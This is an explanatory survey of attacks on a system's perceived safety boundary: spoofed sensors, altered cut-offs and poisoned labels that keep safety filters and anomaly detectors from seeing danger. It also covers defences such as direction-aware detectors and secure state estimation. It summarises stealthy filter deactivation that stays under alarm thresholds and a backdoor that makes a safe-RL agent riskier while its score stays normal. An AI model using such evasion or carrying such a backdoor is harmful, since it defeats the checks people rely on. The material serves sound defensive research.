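# Attacks on how a system perceives its safety boundary

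## What is an attack on a system's perceived safety boundary?

An attack on a system's perceived safety boundary falsifies whatever the system uses to judge danger, so that it runs into danger while passing all its own checks. Many automatic systems have one part that chooses what to do, such as steering a car, running a pump or writing a reply, and another that judges what is dangerous and can halt or correct the first. In a chemical plant, the judging part may be a pressure switch on a shutdown valve. In a robot, it may be a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and alters the unsafe ones. Around a chatbot, it may be a guard model, a separate AI classifier that screens the text going in and out. An attacker who falsifies the basis for this judgement can cause harm without tampering with the part that chooses. Control engineers study this as false-data injection. Machine-learning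 researchers study parts of it as evasion, which means misleading a trained classifier with altered inputs, and as poisoning, which means corrupting the data or labels from which a system learns.

The *policy* is the part of a system that chooses what to do based on what it observes. It may be four lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters. The *safety boundary* is the line between the states or actions that count as safe and those that do not. The *perceived boundary* is the system's position relative to that line according to its signals, settings and training. This may differ from its actual position. An attack on the perceived boundary falsifies those signals, settings or training and leaves the policy unchanged.

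### A tank that must shut down at 10 bar

For example, a pressure tank might have to shut down at 10 bar. A pump fills it, a gauge measures the pressure, and a controller stops the pump as soon as the reading reaches the cut-off. Even if nobody changes the controller's program, there are at least three ways the true pressure could reach 11 bar with the pump still running.

An attacker may make the gauge read 8 bar when the tank is at 11, so the controller compares 8 with its cut-off of 10 and keeps pumping. If the gauge is accurate but someone has changed the cut-off to 15, the controller also keeps pumping at 11. In a third case, a learning program sets the cut-off from old records labelled "safe" or "unsafe". If someone labelled the records at 12 bar safe, the learned cut-off is somewhere above 12, and 11 passes again. The tank is in the same danger each time, but the repairs have little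 in common. Adding a second gauge won't correct a false cut-off, nor will locking the settings panel fix bad records.

Control engineers often express the system's position as a single number, the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For the tank, the margin is the cut-off minus the pressure. The true margin is 10 − 11 = −1 bar. The system computes 10 − 8 = +2 bar with the false gauge, 15 − 11 = +4 bar with the false cut-off, and a little over +1 bar with the false records.

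Arnström and Teixeira (2024) describe such an attack in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*. In their simulations, false measurements bias the state estimate (the system's best guess of its true condition, computed from sensor readings) towards the middle of the safe region. The perceived margin is then larger than the real one, and the safety filter may accept actions that it should have blocked. They define a filter as deactivated when at least one action would pass for the estimated state but fail for the true one. Deactivation alone does not make the system unsafe, because something must also request a dangerous action. For example, a gauge that reads 8 bar when the true pressure is 11 bar causes no further damage while the pump is off. Arnström and Teixeira therefore treat deactivation as the first of two steps. They also point out that an attacker cannot make the system unsafe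 while the filter works and the state estimate is correct.

### When the alarm is right and the pump keeps running

An attacker can also leave the gauge, the cut-off and the records alone and rewrite the controller's program to ignore alarms. When the pressure reaches 11 bar, the gauge reads 11 and the alarm sounds, but the controller keeps pumping. This is a policy attack, in which the system's signals correctly place it beyond the boundary but the controller does not act on them. *PNAct* (2025) gives an example from machine learning, a hidden backdoor that leads an agent trained under safety constraints to take riskier decisions while its ordinary performance score stays the same.

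Failures that involve no attacker can be divided the same way. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives a self-driving car separate failure rates for perception and for the driving policy, and varies them. When perception works, the risk of an accident depends entirely on how often the policy fails after a correct and timely detection. Perception failures are rare in the model, and it is rarer still for both parts to fail on the same hazard, so the policy's failure rate accounts for most of the accident risk. This result applies to accidents under the chosen parameters. It gives no reassurance about attacks, because an attacker who can falsify a sensor can choose to do so when the reading matters most.

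An attacker can also leave the system's judgement of danger and its policy intact and interfere with the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out its commands. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) lists actuators as a separate target. For example, the controller may correctly order a pump to stop, but the attacker changes the order on the wire.

### Putting the truth back

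To tell the two main cases apart, we can keep the policy's rule fixed but let its actions change, restore the true signal, setting or label, and check whether the behaviour becomes safe. Once the gauge reads 11 again, the unchanged controller stops the pump, so the attack was on the perceived boundary. The rewritten controller already has a true reading, so there is nothing to restore and the pump keeps running.

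The idea behind the test comes from the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular past event. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if the facts and the outcome both occurred, changing those facts alone would have changed the outcome, and changing only part of the set would not have been enough. They apply this to simulated self-driving cars by removing or moving an obstacle, running the same controller again, and checking whether the same crash follows.

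The third condition matters in practice because attackers can falsify two things at once. Suppose an attacker makes the gauge read 8 bar when the true pressure is 11, and also raises the cut-off from 10 to 15. If an investigator restores only the gauge, the controller compares 11 with 15 and keeps pumping. If the investigator restores only the cut-off, it compares 8 with 10 and keeps pumping. Tested one at a time, neither falsification appears to cause the failure. Either one is sufficient for the failure, so there are two separate minimal explanations of it, but only changing both prevents it. Yaacov and colleagues extend an older measure of responsibility to account for how large a change would have averted the failure. The older measure sets a fact's responsibility at one divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it, which gives the gauge and the cut-off a half each.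 The sensible order is therefore to restore everything first and, if the tank becomes safe, put the falsifications back one at a time.

One could also run the test by leaving the signals as they are and replacing the policy. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) do something close to this in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They take a suspect component, such as a learned controller, and search in a simulator for different input-output behaviour that removes the violation, keeping everything else the same. If the search succeeds, the system with the new behaviour is certain to meet its requirement in that scenario, and if it fails, there is a high probability that the component did not cause the violation. They repaired learned controllers this way on a standard benchmark in which a car has to climb out of a valley.

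When sorting attacks, however, preventing the accident by changing the policy does not by itself show that the original policy was at fault, because a different policy can compensate for a false signal. For example, a controller that stops the pump at a reading of 7 would keep the tank safe even if the gauge read 3 bar low, but the error would still be in the gauge. The test therefore starts by restoring the signal's true value, not just any value that prevents the accident.

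The reverse experiment, in which a sound system receives errors, is easier to run because the experimenter knows the truth from the start. *EMPERROR* (2024) simulates the mistakes of three modern camera-based object detectors and feeds them to a driving planner that learned by imitation. Even minor, plausible detection errors could make the unchanged planner behave unsafely.

The test is harder to carry out outside a simulator. Lu and colleagues assume a deterministic system, a known starting state and a simulator that reproduces the run, but the owner of a burst tank has only some logs and perhaps a second gauge. A negative result also does not prove that the policy is at fault, because an actuator may have failed, or the engineers may have set the limit at 10 bar for a tank that could hold only 9.

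### Safety as a limit on cost

The harder cases involve systems that learn to act safely, most of which use a form of safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost signal, which marks unsafe steps and is kept separate from the reward. The program must then maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit *d*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this formulation to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. For the tank, the reward might be the litres processed and the cost one point for every second above 10 bar. Many training methods multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result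 from the reward. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

Because the limit applies to expected time, a policy that spends no time above 10 bar in nine runs and 50 seconds in the tenth exactly meets a limit of 5 seconds. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this kind of limit with those that must hold at every step, which are stricter, harder to learn, and often enforced by an external mechanism such as a safety filter.

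### Two hard cases

The test can distinguish a changed threshold from a changed policy when the threshold is stored separately from the rule that reads it. A controller that stops at 15 bar instead of 10 behaves differently, and could fairly be called a different controller. But an operator can restore the 10 without touching the program, and the program then stops the pump. Security modelling treats settings the same way. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) analyses a system whose front end shows an error. Holding every other component in its state after the failure and changing only a misconfigured user database identifies the database as the actual cause.

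This distinction is harder to apply to learned policies. According to Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most methods that learn safe behaviour from a fixed dataset train for one preset cost limit, and the finished policy stays tied to it. Their own method takes the target cost as an input, so an operator can change the network's behaviour by changing the limit, without retraining. Falsifying that input is plainly an attack on the perceived boundary. If the limit was falsified before training a fixed-limit policy, however, the finished policy has no separate limit to correct. Undoing the attack means restoring the true limit and retraining with the same program and data, which is a very loose reading of "keep the policy fixed". Since the attack changed the boundary but damaged the policy, it seems better to record both than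 to choose one.

Even an adjustable policy may fail the test without having been attacked. Bai and colleagues show that the gap between the requested and actual cost can be large when the training data contain few runs with the requested combination of reward and cost. After an operator restores a strict limit, the policy may still exceed it because too few runs in the data had both low cost and high reward.

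The other hard case is a network trained end to end, from camera image to steering command, with no separate safety component. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that in robots, sensing, deciding and controlling can share one model or be spread over several components. When they share one model, there is no cut-off to inspect and no alarm to compare with the actual situation. We can still replace the altered image with the real one and run the network again. If it drives safely on the real image and dangerously on the altered one, the false image caused the failure.

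This leaves open how the attack worked. The altered image may have hidden the obstacle, or the network may have registered the obstacle and been pushed towards a bad action by something else in the picture. *VLAN* (2026), which tests vision-language models on navigation, tries to separate these cases by scoring both whether the model's text names the right kind of obstacle and whether the movement it predicts succeeds. A correct name with a failed movement counts as a planning failure. The two models that did worst at acting, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Molmo2-8B, got both wrong in 63.4% and 61.4% of runs respectively. These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, and as *VLAN* points out, they give only an upper bound on the share of failures due to perception, since a model that misnamed the obstacle might have failed anyway. What a model writes about an obstacle also may not be what drives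 its movements. The problem is worse if the falsification happened in training, because there is no separate safety part to retrain while leaving the rest unchanged. For such networks the distinction between boundary and policy is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it is indirect.

### Sorting the attacks

Most attacks on the perceived boundary can be classified by what is false, when it became false, and in which direction the system errs. The system can judge an unsafe case safe (a *missed danger*, or false negative) or a safe case unsafe (a *false alarm*, or false positive). Both errors can occur in the tank example.

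| What is false | Usual time | Missed danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Running | Gauge reads 8 at a true 11 bar | Gauge reads 11 at a true 8 bar |
| Setting | Running | Cut-off at 15 instead of 10 | Cut-off at 6 instead of 10 |
| Label | Training | Records at 12 bar carry the label "safe" | Records at 7 bar carry the label "unsafe" |

Feeding a system false signals while it runs is called spoofing. Poisoning belongs to training. The times in the table are the usual ones and there are exceptions: an attacker may falsify the sensor logs in a training set and leave every label alone, or set a false cost limit before training begins. Cost signals belong with the labels, since they too tell a learner what counts as unsafe. Huang and Zhu observe that when the environment or a remote supervisor supplies the cost, it can be false even though the agent observes its state accurately.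 (Their "cost" is the whole quantity that the agent tries to minimise, with no separate safety limit.)

Much of this sorting goes back to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, who had spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind. They sort attacks along three axes. The first is influence. *Causative* attacks alter training through the training data, while *exploratory* attacks probe or analyse the trained learner without altering its training. The second is specificity, which ranges from one chosen target to any target. The third is the kind of harm. An *integrity* attack makes the system miss a danger by getting intrusions classified as normal. An *availability* attack causes so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system becomes unusable, and an administrator may switch it off.

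The first axis corresponds to the question of when, and the third is similar to the question of direction but not identical. One well-timed false alarm that shuts down a plant for an afternoon fits neither of their classes well. Barreno and colleagues also saw that training and running are hard to separate in a system that keeps learning in use, where a gradual attack may be hard to notice. Their defences, which they called speculative, include testing the learner after training on a set of known intrusions. For the tank, engineers could use a handful of records whose status they know for certain. A single trusted record at 12 bar would show that the cut-off is false.

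The current reference work is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides attacks on predictive systems into those at training and those at deployment, and names three goals: breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. The privacy goal has no counterpart here, since stealing information does not falsify anything. The taxonomy also lists what an attacker might control or have access to, which includes the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the data the model receives in use, the source code, and the ability to query the model. Backdoors need control of both training data and later inputs, so they span both stages. The taxonomy also includes the Boundary Attack, which is unrelated to safety boundaries. It searches for inputs that a classifier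 gets wrong, using only the labels that the classifier returns.

Neither taxonomy has an obvious place for the cut-off that someone changed from 10 to 15. Barreno and colleagues deal only with systems that learn, and a cut-off typed in by hand is not learned. Vassilev and colleagues would cover a threshold stored among a model's parameters, but they leave attacks on the platform around the model to traditional cybersecurity, and that platform includes a plant's configuration file. An engineer who checks a system against either taxonomy could therefore go through every entry without looking at the settings panel.

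## How does a false sensor reading make a safety filter approve a dangerous action?

False readings can make a safety filter approve an unsafe request by making it estimate that the system is further from danger than it is. The tank's controller only had to compare one reading with one number. The safety of a vehicle or robot depends on a combination of quantities, such as distance and speed, and the sensors may measure only some of them.

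A safety filter may check commands from a computer or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these filters, opens with an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system leaves the pilot's commands alone until a collision is close, and it needs an accurate estimate of the aircraft's height and motion to judge when that is.

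### From sensor to action

The sensors send their readings to an *observer*, a program that computes the state estimate. The observer uses a model of the system to predict the next reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference, called the *residual*. The Kalman filter, a common type of observer, sets the strength of the correction based on the expected noise in the sensors and in the motion. An *anomaly detector* raises an alarm if the residual is too large. The safety filter uses the state estimate to determine which actions meet its safety condition, and passes on the one closest to the requested action.

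One widely used condition comes from *control barrier functions*, of which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard account. A control barrier function is a formula for the safety margin, *h*, chosen so that at least one available action always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The margin may shrink no faster than α(h), so the filter allows almost any action deep inside the safe region but no further loss of margin on the boundary. If α(h) is 2h, for example, a margin that always shrank at the maximum allowed rate would halve about every 0.35 seconds and never reach zero.

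Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who in the 1940s worked out the condition that must hold on a region's boundary for a system to stay inside. The modern condition applies throughout the safe region, so a filter can start to correct the system before it reaches the boundary. Under mild mathematical assumptions, a system that starts inside and always meets the condition stays inside. If noise or an error in the model pushes it out, meeting the same condition drives it back.

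This guarantee concerns the true state, but the filter has only an estimate, and it computes both the margin and the margin's rate of change as if that estimate were correct. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* that this is a problem even without an attacker. When a robot estimates its position from a camera and motion sensors, the estimate drifts between satellite fixes, and the drift can make the safety guarantee meaningless unless the filter allows for it.

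### A vehicle approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A useful safety margin therefore has to measure whether the car can still stop, not just its distance from the wall.

In their simplified version, the wall stands at position 0 and the vehicle approaches from the negative side. Its position is x₁, its speed towards the wall is x₂, and the control *u* runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). Under full braking the vehicle needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop. The margin is

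h = −2x₁ − x₂²

which is twice the distance that would remain between the vehicle and the wall after an emergency stop.

Arnström and Teixeira, whose attack on safety filters appeared in the previous section, use this vehicle with α(h) = 2h. As it approaches the wall, its margin changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u). The barrier condition requires this rate to be at least −2h, so u ≤ h/x₂ − 1. Suppose the vehicle is at −0.5 with a speed of 0.9, but the estimate puts it at −1.0 with the same speed.

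| | True state | False estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Distance needed to stop | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Safety margin *h* | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Fastest permitted loss of margin, per second | 0.38 | 2.38 |
| Permitted control | u ≤ −0.79 | u ≤ 0.32 |

In the true state, the filter would require hard braking. Its arithmetic is correct, but it uses the false estimate and so permits acceleration. If the policy requests full acceleration, the filter reduces the request to 0.32. At that acceleration, the true margin would be gone in about 0.08 seconds, after which even full braking could not prevent a crash.

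A reading can also be wrong because it is late. Gao and colleagues list sufficiently fresh state estimates among the requirements for effective filtering. At a speed of 0.9, a position reading a tenth of a second old is off by 0.09, which is nearly all of the 0.095 margin the vehicle had.

### Errors too small for the alarm

A sudden jump of half a unit in the position reading would probably set off the anomaly detector. In Arnström and Teixeira's simulations, the false readings never differed from the predicted ones by more than the detector's threshold, which was 0.001 in a run that began 1.75 units from the wall.

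Small errors in sensor readings can matter because they accumulate. The observer makes each prediction from its current estimate, which earlier false readings have already shifted. The detector then compares the next false reading with a prediction that is also slightly wrong, so the difference between them stays small. If the errors are all in the same direction, the estimate can drift far from the true state without the detector flagging any reading.

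The simulated vehicle started at rest and ran for three seconds. The attack requires the controller to request something unsafe, and here it requested full acceleration throughout. During the attack, the estimated path stayed inside the safe region while the vehicle left it and passed the wall. The vehicle also left the safe region when the sensors measured only position, though more slowly, because the attacker had fewer readings to falsify. When Arnström and Teixeira instead added errors of the same size in random directions, the filter kept the vehicle safe. A filter that handles random noise well may therefore still fail against an attacker who can choose the direction of the errors.

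For these simulations, Arnström and Teixeira assume the attacker can replace the readings at will and knows how the observer turns readings into corrections and where the detector's threshold lies. The attacker also needs the current state estimate and the margin the filter computes from it. An attacker who cannot read the estimate directly could run a copy of the observer, but would then also need the model of the vehicle and its starting state.

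### Watching the direction of the errors

Arnström and Teixeira also propose a defence, based on the fact that the attack has to push the estimate towards the middle of the safe region. An ordinary anomaly detector measures only the size of the residual, while theirs also uses its direction to check whether the resulting correction makes the system appear safer.

The detector gives each residual a score, which is 1 if the residual is as large as the ordinary detector tolerates and points straight towards greater apparent safety, and −1 if it is equally large but points the opposite way. Random errors should push the score in both directions and largely cancel out, so the detector averages it over a short period and raises an alarm if the average is too high. In the simulation, with an averaging period of 0.25 seconds and an alarm level of 0.9, it flagged the attack after about 0.2 seconds.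 The random errors, which were harmless, did not set it off.

Most of that delay comes from the averaging. The attack scored 1 at every moment, and an average over 0.25 seconds needs about 0.23 seconds of such scores to rise from zero to 0.9. The alarm came early enough in the example because a vehicle accelerating from rest at full power covers only about 0.02 of the 1.75 units in 0.2 seconds. A shorter averaging period would make the alarm faster but more sensitive to chance runs of noise.

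The evidence for the detector is still limited. Arnström and Teixeira tested it only in simulation, on this one vehicle, and compared the attack only with random errors. They did not report how often it raises false alarms over long periods of normal operation, or how it performs against an attacker who knows about it.

### An attacker who starts with less knowledge

*Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, December 2024), a follow-up paper, relaxes several of these demanding assumptions. The attacker starts without knowing the system's model, the shape of its safe region or the settings of its observer, and learns substitutes for them by watching the system's signals. The attacker must still be able to alter the sensor readings and to see both the control actions and the readings that the observer predicts. The approach also extends to safety filters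 that do not use control barrier functions.

The attack was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. After 100 seconds of observation, the attacker had learned enough to drive the pendulum out of its safe region while the state estimate stayed inside. The residuals were no larger than ordinary measurement noise.

The unsafe torque requests in this example came from a controller designed to balance the pendulum, without anyone issuing a reckless command. A controller of this kind uses the same state estimate as the safety filter, so false readings can distort both the request and the filter's check on it. This shared source of error makes the filter a weaker second line of defence than it appears.

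The residuals showed a clear bias once the attack began. Arnström and Teixeira suggest that a direction-based detector could pick up this bias, and they cite their earlier design, but they did not run it on the pendulum.

### Leaving room for error

Many filters already allow for some error in the state estimate by requiring an action to be safe for every state within a set distance of the estimate. The vehicle at −0.5 would be better protected if its filter always assumed that the wall might be half a unit closer than it appeared. However, the right distance is hard to choose. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares several such filters on obstacle avoidance, without an attacker. The existing methods were either safe but overcautious, or efficient but prone to collisions.

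Attackers make it harder to choose how much estimation error a safety filter should allow for. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how far the estimate of a simple simulated system's state could be from its true state. Under ordinary disturbances, the error could not exceed about 1.22. If an attacker controlled all the sensors but stayed below the alarm threshold, the limit rose to about 19.37, nearly 16 times as much. A filter that allowed for an error of 1.22 kept the system safe in normal operation, but a 2024 attack drove the system into an unsafe state. With an allowance of 19.37, the system stayed safe in both cases.

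A filter that allows for the larger error may forbid a great deal of useful activity. Engineers could instead lower the alarm threshold, which reduces the error an attacker can cause without being detected. Stafström and colleagues prove that if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms in normal operation, the error limit under attack is never smaller than the ordinary one, and they expect it to be larger in almost every practical case. Some false alarms may therefore be unavoidable if a filter designed for ordinary errors is also to withstand attacks. Across 1,000 randomly generated systems, they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without a significant rise in false alarms. But in the system with the 19.37 limit, no threshold would have brought the error under attack down to the ordinary level.

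A third option is to redesign the observer to give the readings less weight. This limits what false readings can do, but usually makes the estimate less accurate when the readings are true. None of these measures is enough for a system that is unstable by itself, such as the inverted pendulum. An attacker who controls every sensor of such a system can make the error grow without limit, unless a separate local controller keeps the system stable. Defenders have more options when some sensors remain trustworthy, and *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter for that situation on a real drone.

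### True readings and unsuitable settings

Accurate readings do not guarantee safety either. Suppose the vehicle's brakes are only half as strong as the filter assumes. At a speed of 0.9, the vehicle needs a distance of 0.81 to stop, but the wall is 0.5 away. It is certain to crash, yet the filter still computes a positive margin of 0.19 from the correct position and speed reported by the observer. This resembles the tank whose engineers set the limit at 10 bar when it could hold only 9.

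A filter may also protect the wrong quantity. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier-based filter can keep its chosen margin positive while other parts of the system's state grow without limit, even though they would have stayed bounded without the filter.

*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit unsuitable settings in humanoid robots. The robot takes requests from several people, as one delivering medicine in a hospital might. The attacker is an ordinary user who requests an extra task, which the robot's scheduler places before one already waiting. The robot can do either task safely on its own, but the extra task leaves its body in a position from which the next movement ends in a collision or a standstill. The attacker does not tamper with the sensors or the software, and the filter receives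 the true state throughout.

The failures come from a setting that fixes how quickly the filter must move the robot away from danger once it intervenes. In one case, the robot's arm was moving fast when the filter intervened, and the filter slowed it too gently to prevent a collision with the obstacle. A higher setting prevented the collision. Raising it further made the attack work again, because the filter then required a faster correction than the arm could deliver. The workable range was narrow and changed with the task and the position of the obstacle.

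Bao and colleagues found successful attacks on all seven types of filter they simulated, and reproduced one for each type on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. This is stronger physical evidence than exists for the sensor attacks on the vehicle and the pendulum. But the researchers chose both the obstacle's position and the extra task, which an attacker in a real hospital might be unable to do. The tests on the real robot covered only upper-body movements around a stationary obstacle.

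Bao and colleagues ran further simulations of scenarios they had already found to be vulnerable, and about 35% of randomly chosen extra tasks caused a failure. (They give the number of scenarios as 35 in the text and 40 in the results.) This failure rate does not show how common vulnerable scenarios are, which they say they cannot estimate. They assume that the attacker knows the filter's settings, the layout of the room and the robot's next task.

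This is not an attack on the perceived boundary as defined here, because nobody falsifies anything. There is no true reading to restore, and a detector that looks for suspicious residuals would have nothing to flag. The remedies also differ. Bao and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to stop users from inserting new tasks ahead of those already scheduled, though this makes the system less flexible. Longer-term options include filters that adjust their settings to the task and filters that check several steps ahead whether a safe action will still be available. An emergency stop is of limited help, since a humanoid that stops abruptly may fall over.

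## Can a system stay safe when some of its sensors lie?

A system can stay safe when some of its sensors give false readings if the true ones reveal enough to work out its state, or at least narrow it down to a few possibilities. Control engineers call working out the state in this way *secure state estimation*. Its main guarantee applies to linear systems, in which the readings and the next state are weighted sums of the current state and the commands. When at most *q* sensors are false and the rest are noise-free, a program can recover the state with certainty if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces this condition to 2014 work by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, which Shoukry and Tabuada later refined.

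### What the readings can establish

A system is *observable* if its sensor readings and the commands it received over a short period are enough to determine its state. The sensors don't have to measure every quantity directly. For example, a car with only a position sensor is observable, because two positions a second apart give its speed. A car with only a speedometer is not observable, because the readings show how far it has travelled but not where it started. A system is *k-sparse observable* if it stays observable after any *k* sensors are removed.

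For example, three sensors might measure the distance to the same wall and read 10, 10 and 14 metres. If at most one reading is false, the distance must be 10, since a true distance of 14 would make two of them false. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 14, either could be false, and the system can't calculate which.

| Sensors (at most one false) | Readings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | The distance could be anything |
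| Two | 10, 14 | One sensor is false, and the distance is 10 or 14 |
| Three | 10, 10, 14 | The distance is 10 |

The system therefore needs two sensors to notice this false reading and three to correct it. In general, a system can detect any attack on *q* sensors if it is *q*-sparse observable, but it must be 2*q*-sparse observable to be sure of the true state.

The number 2*q* comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Each explanation allows for at most *q* false sensors, so at most 2*q* sensors are false under one or both. The remaining sensors must fit both explanations. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to make a false state fit the readings as well as the true one.

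### Acting safely for every possible state

When the readings leave it possible that a wall is either 10 or 14 metres away, a safe controller has to choose an action that is safe at both distances. A vehicle approaching the wall can brake as if it were 10 metres away. But such an action doesn't always exist. If a drone might be drifting towards a wall on its left or one on its right, and must correct its course immediately, no single command is safe in both cases.

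Tan and colleagues built a safety filter that handles several possible states at once. If up to three of eight sensors may give false readings, at least five must be accurate. The filter looks for a state that explains the recent readings of each group of five, and discards the group if it finds none. The states it finds are the *plausible states*, and the true state is always among them. The filter then applies the barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, to every plausible state. From the actions that meet all these conditions, it picks the one closest to the requested action.

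If every plausible state starts inside the safe region and the filter can find such an action at every step, the system stays inside. The guarantee holds no matter how large the false readings are, even if the attacker knows the system's state and its defences.

A simulated vehicle moved on a flat surface. It had two position sensors and two speed sensors for each of the two axes. The attacker falsified three of the eight sensors so that they described a consistent but false path. The filter found four plausible states. One was true, one was the attacker's, and the other two combined the true values along one axis with the false values along the other. The filter kept the vehicle within its position and speed limits and changed the requested commands only when necessary.

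Tan and colleagues also calculated that, if any one sensor might be false, they could guarantee before this vehicle set off that it would stay within a speed limit, but not within a position limit. Four sensors carry information about the speed along each axis, because the two position sensors also reveal it. Only two carry information about position, so if one of them is false, the system can't tell which one to trust, as in the example of 10 and 14 metres.

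### The cost of checking every group

The number of groups rises steeply with the number of sensors. There are 56 ways to choose which three of eight sensors are false, 462 ways to choose five of 11, and 352,716 ways to choose ten of 21. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Sparsity in control problems*, a survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), describes two common approaches to such problems. One replaces the count of false sensors with a quantity easier to minimise, and the other builds a solution step by step without considering every combination.

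A filter may not need the exact list of plausible states. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) splits the system's motion into components that evolve independently. For each component, the method keeps every value that enough sensors support. It then uses the most dangerous value of each component without checking whether those values could occur together, so the filter can be stricter than necessary but never too lenient.

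The fast method was tested on a simulated unstable system with 11 sensors, five of them false. Nine sensors carried information about each component, so at least four of the nine had to be true, and the method kept any value that four or more supported. Without a filter, the requested commands drove the system out of its safe region. The fast method kept it inside, as did two slower methods that calculated the plausible states exactly. The fast method kept the system further from the boundary and changed the commands more, though the difference was moderate. The tests did not include measurement noise.

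### Noise, nonlinear motion and a real drone

Even uncompromised sensors rarely agree exactly. Two of them might measure the same distance as 9.9 and 10.1 metres, so a filter has to accept small differences. If the noise has a known limit, each plausible state becomes a small region, and the filter must leave enough margin to keep the system safe for every state in that region. Tan and colleagues used this approach in the secure safety filter they tested on a drone.

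The drone flew a circuit close to the edges of a square that it was not allowed to leave. The researchers falsified one of its eight position and speed signals in four ways, by holding it constant, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it. In the real flights with an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every case except the added noise. With the secure filter, it returned to the square and resumed its circuit. When the signal was shifted, the drone kept further from one side of the square than it needed to.

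The guarantee holds only while the filter can find an action that is safe for every plausible state. When it could not, the drone received a command to stop moving, which is a reasonable fallback for a hovering drone but would not work for an aeroplane. The flights also did not show how the filter handles the ordinary differences between two separate flight controllers. The drone carried a second controller with its own sensors, but the second set of signals was an exact copy of the first, which the researchers then falsified.

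The drone filter used a simplified linear model. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems, where the readings may determine the state only approximately. Suppose that any large enough group of unspoofed sensors can place the state within a distance δ of an estimate. If the system has enough spare sensors for the 2*q* condition, every plausible state lies within 4δ of the true state, because the two lie in overlapping regions that are each at most 2δ across.

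Their simulated vehicle had five sensors, which measured its two coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. Any three were enough to work out its state, unless it stood still or moved exactly along one axis. The attacker falsified both coordinates, the only readings available to a remote controller. The vehicle then appeared to follow its intended path but actually left the permitted strip. Adding a filter that used all five sensors kept it inside. With two false sensors, the 2*q* condition would have required any single sensor to be enough to work out the state. This condition was not met, so the filter again depended on finding an action that was safe for every plausible state.

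### Recovering only what safety requires

A safety system may not need to know the whole state. In the wall example, the vehicle's colour and its position along the wall don't affect whether it can stop. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a version of the 2*q* condition that covers only the quantities that safety depends on.

The setting is a mobile phone network run by a learned policy. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the network approaches an unsafe condition, but many of its measurements come from phones, which an attacker may own. In the example network, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to recover the whole state, two if it only had to predict outages in individual cells, and three if safety depended only on the total load. How much tolerance the monitor gains by estimating only what the safety rule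 requires depends on the rule, and some rules allow no gain.

Trusted measurements helped more. Adding three counters inside the base station, where phones could not influence them, let the system tolerate six false channels instead of two. The counters alone were enough to determine the state, so every other channel could be false at once. An operator with a limited budget may therefore benefit more from a few well-protected sensors than from many ordinary ones.

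If too many channels are false, a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce identical readings. No monitor can tell them apart, however much computing power or training data it has, so it must either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger. Al-Eryani contrasts this with an earlier detector of forged network measurements, which caught 62% to 99% of them, depending on how much the attacker had exaggerated the values. A better detector might catch more of those forgeries, but it could not distinguish between identical readings.

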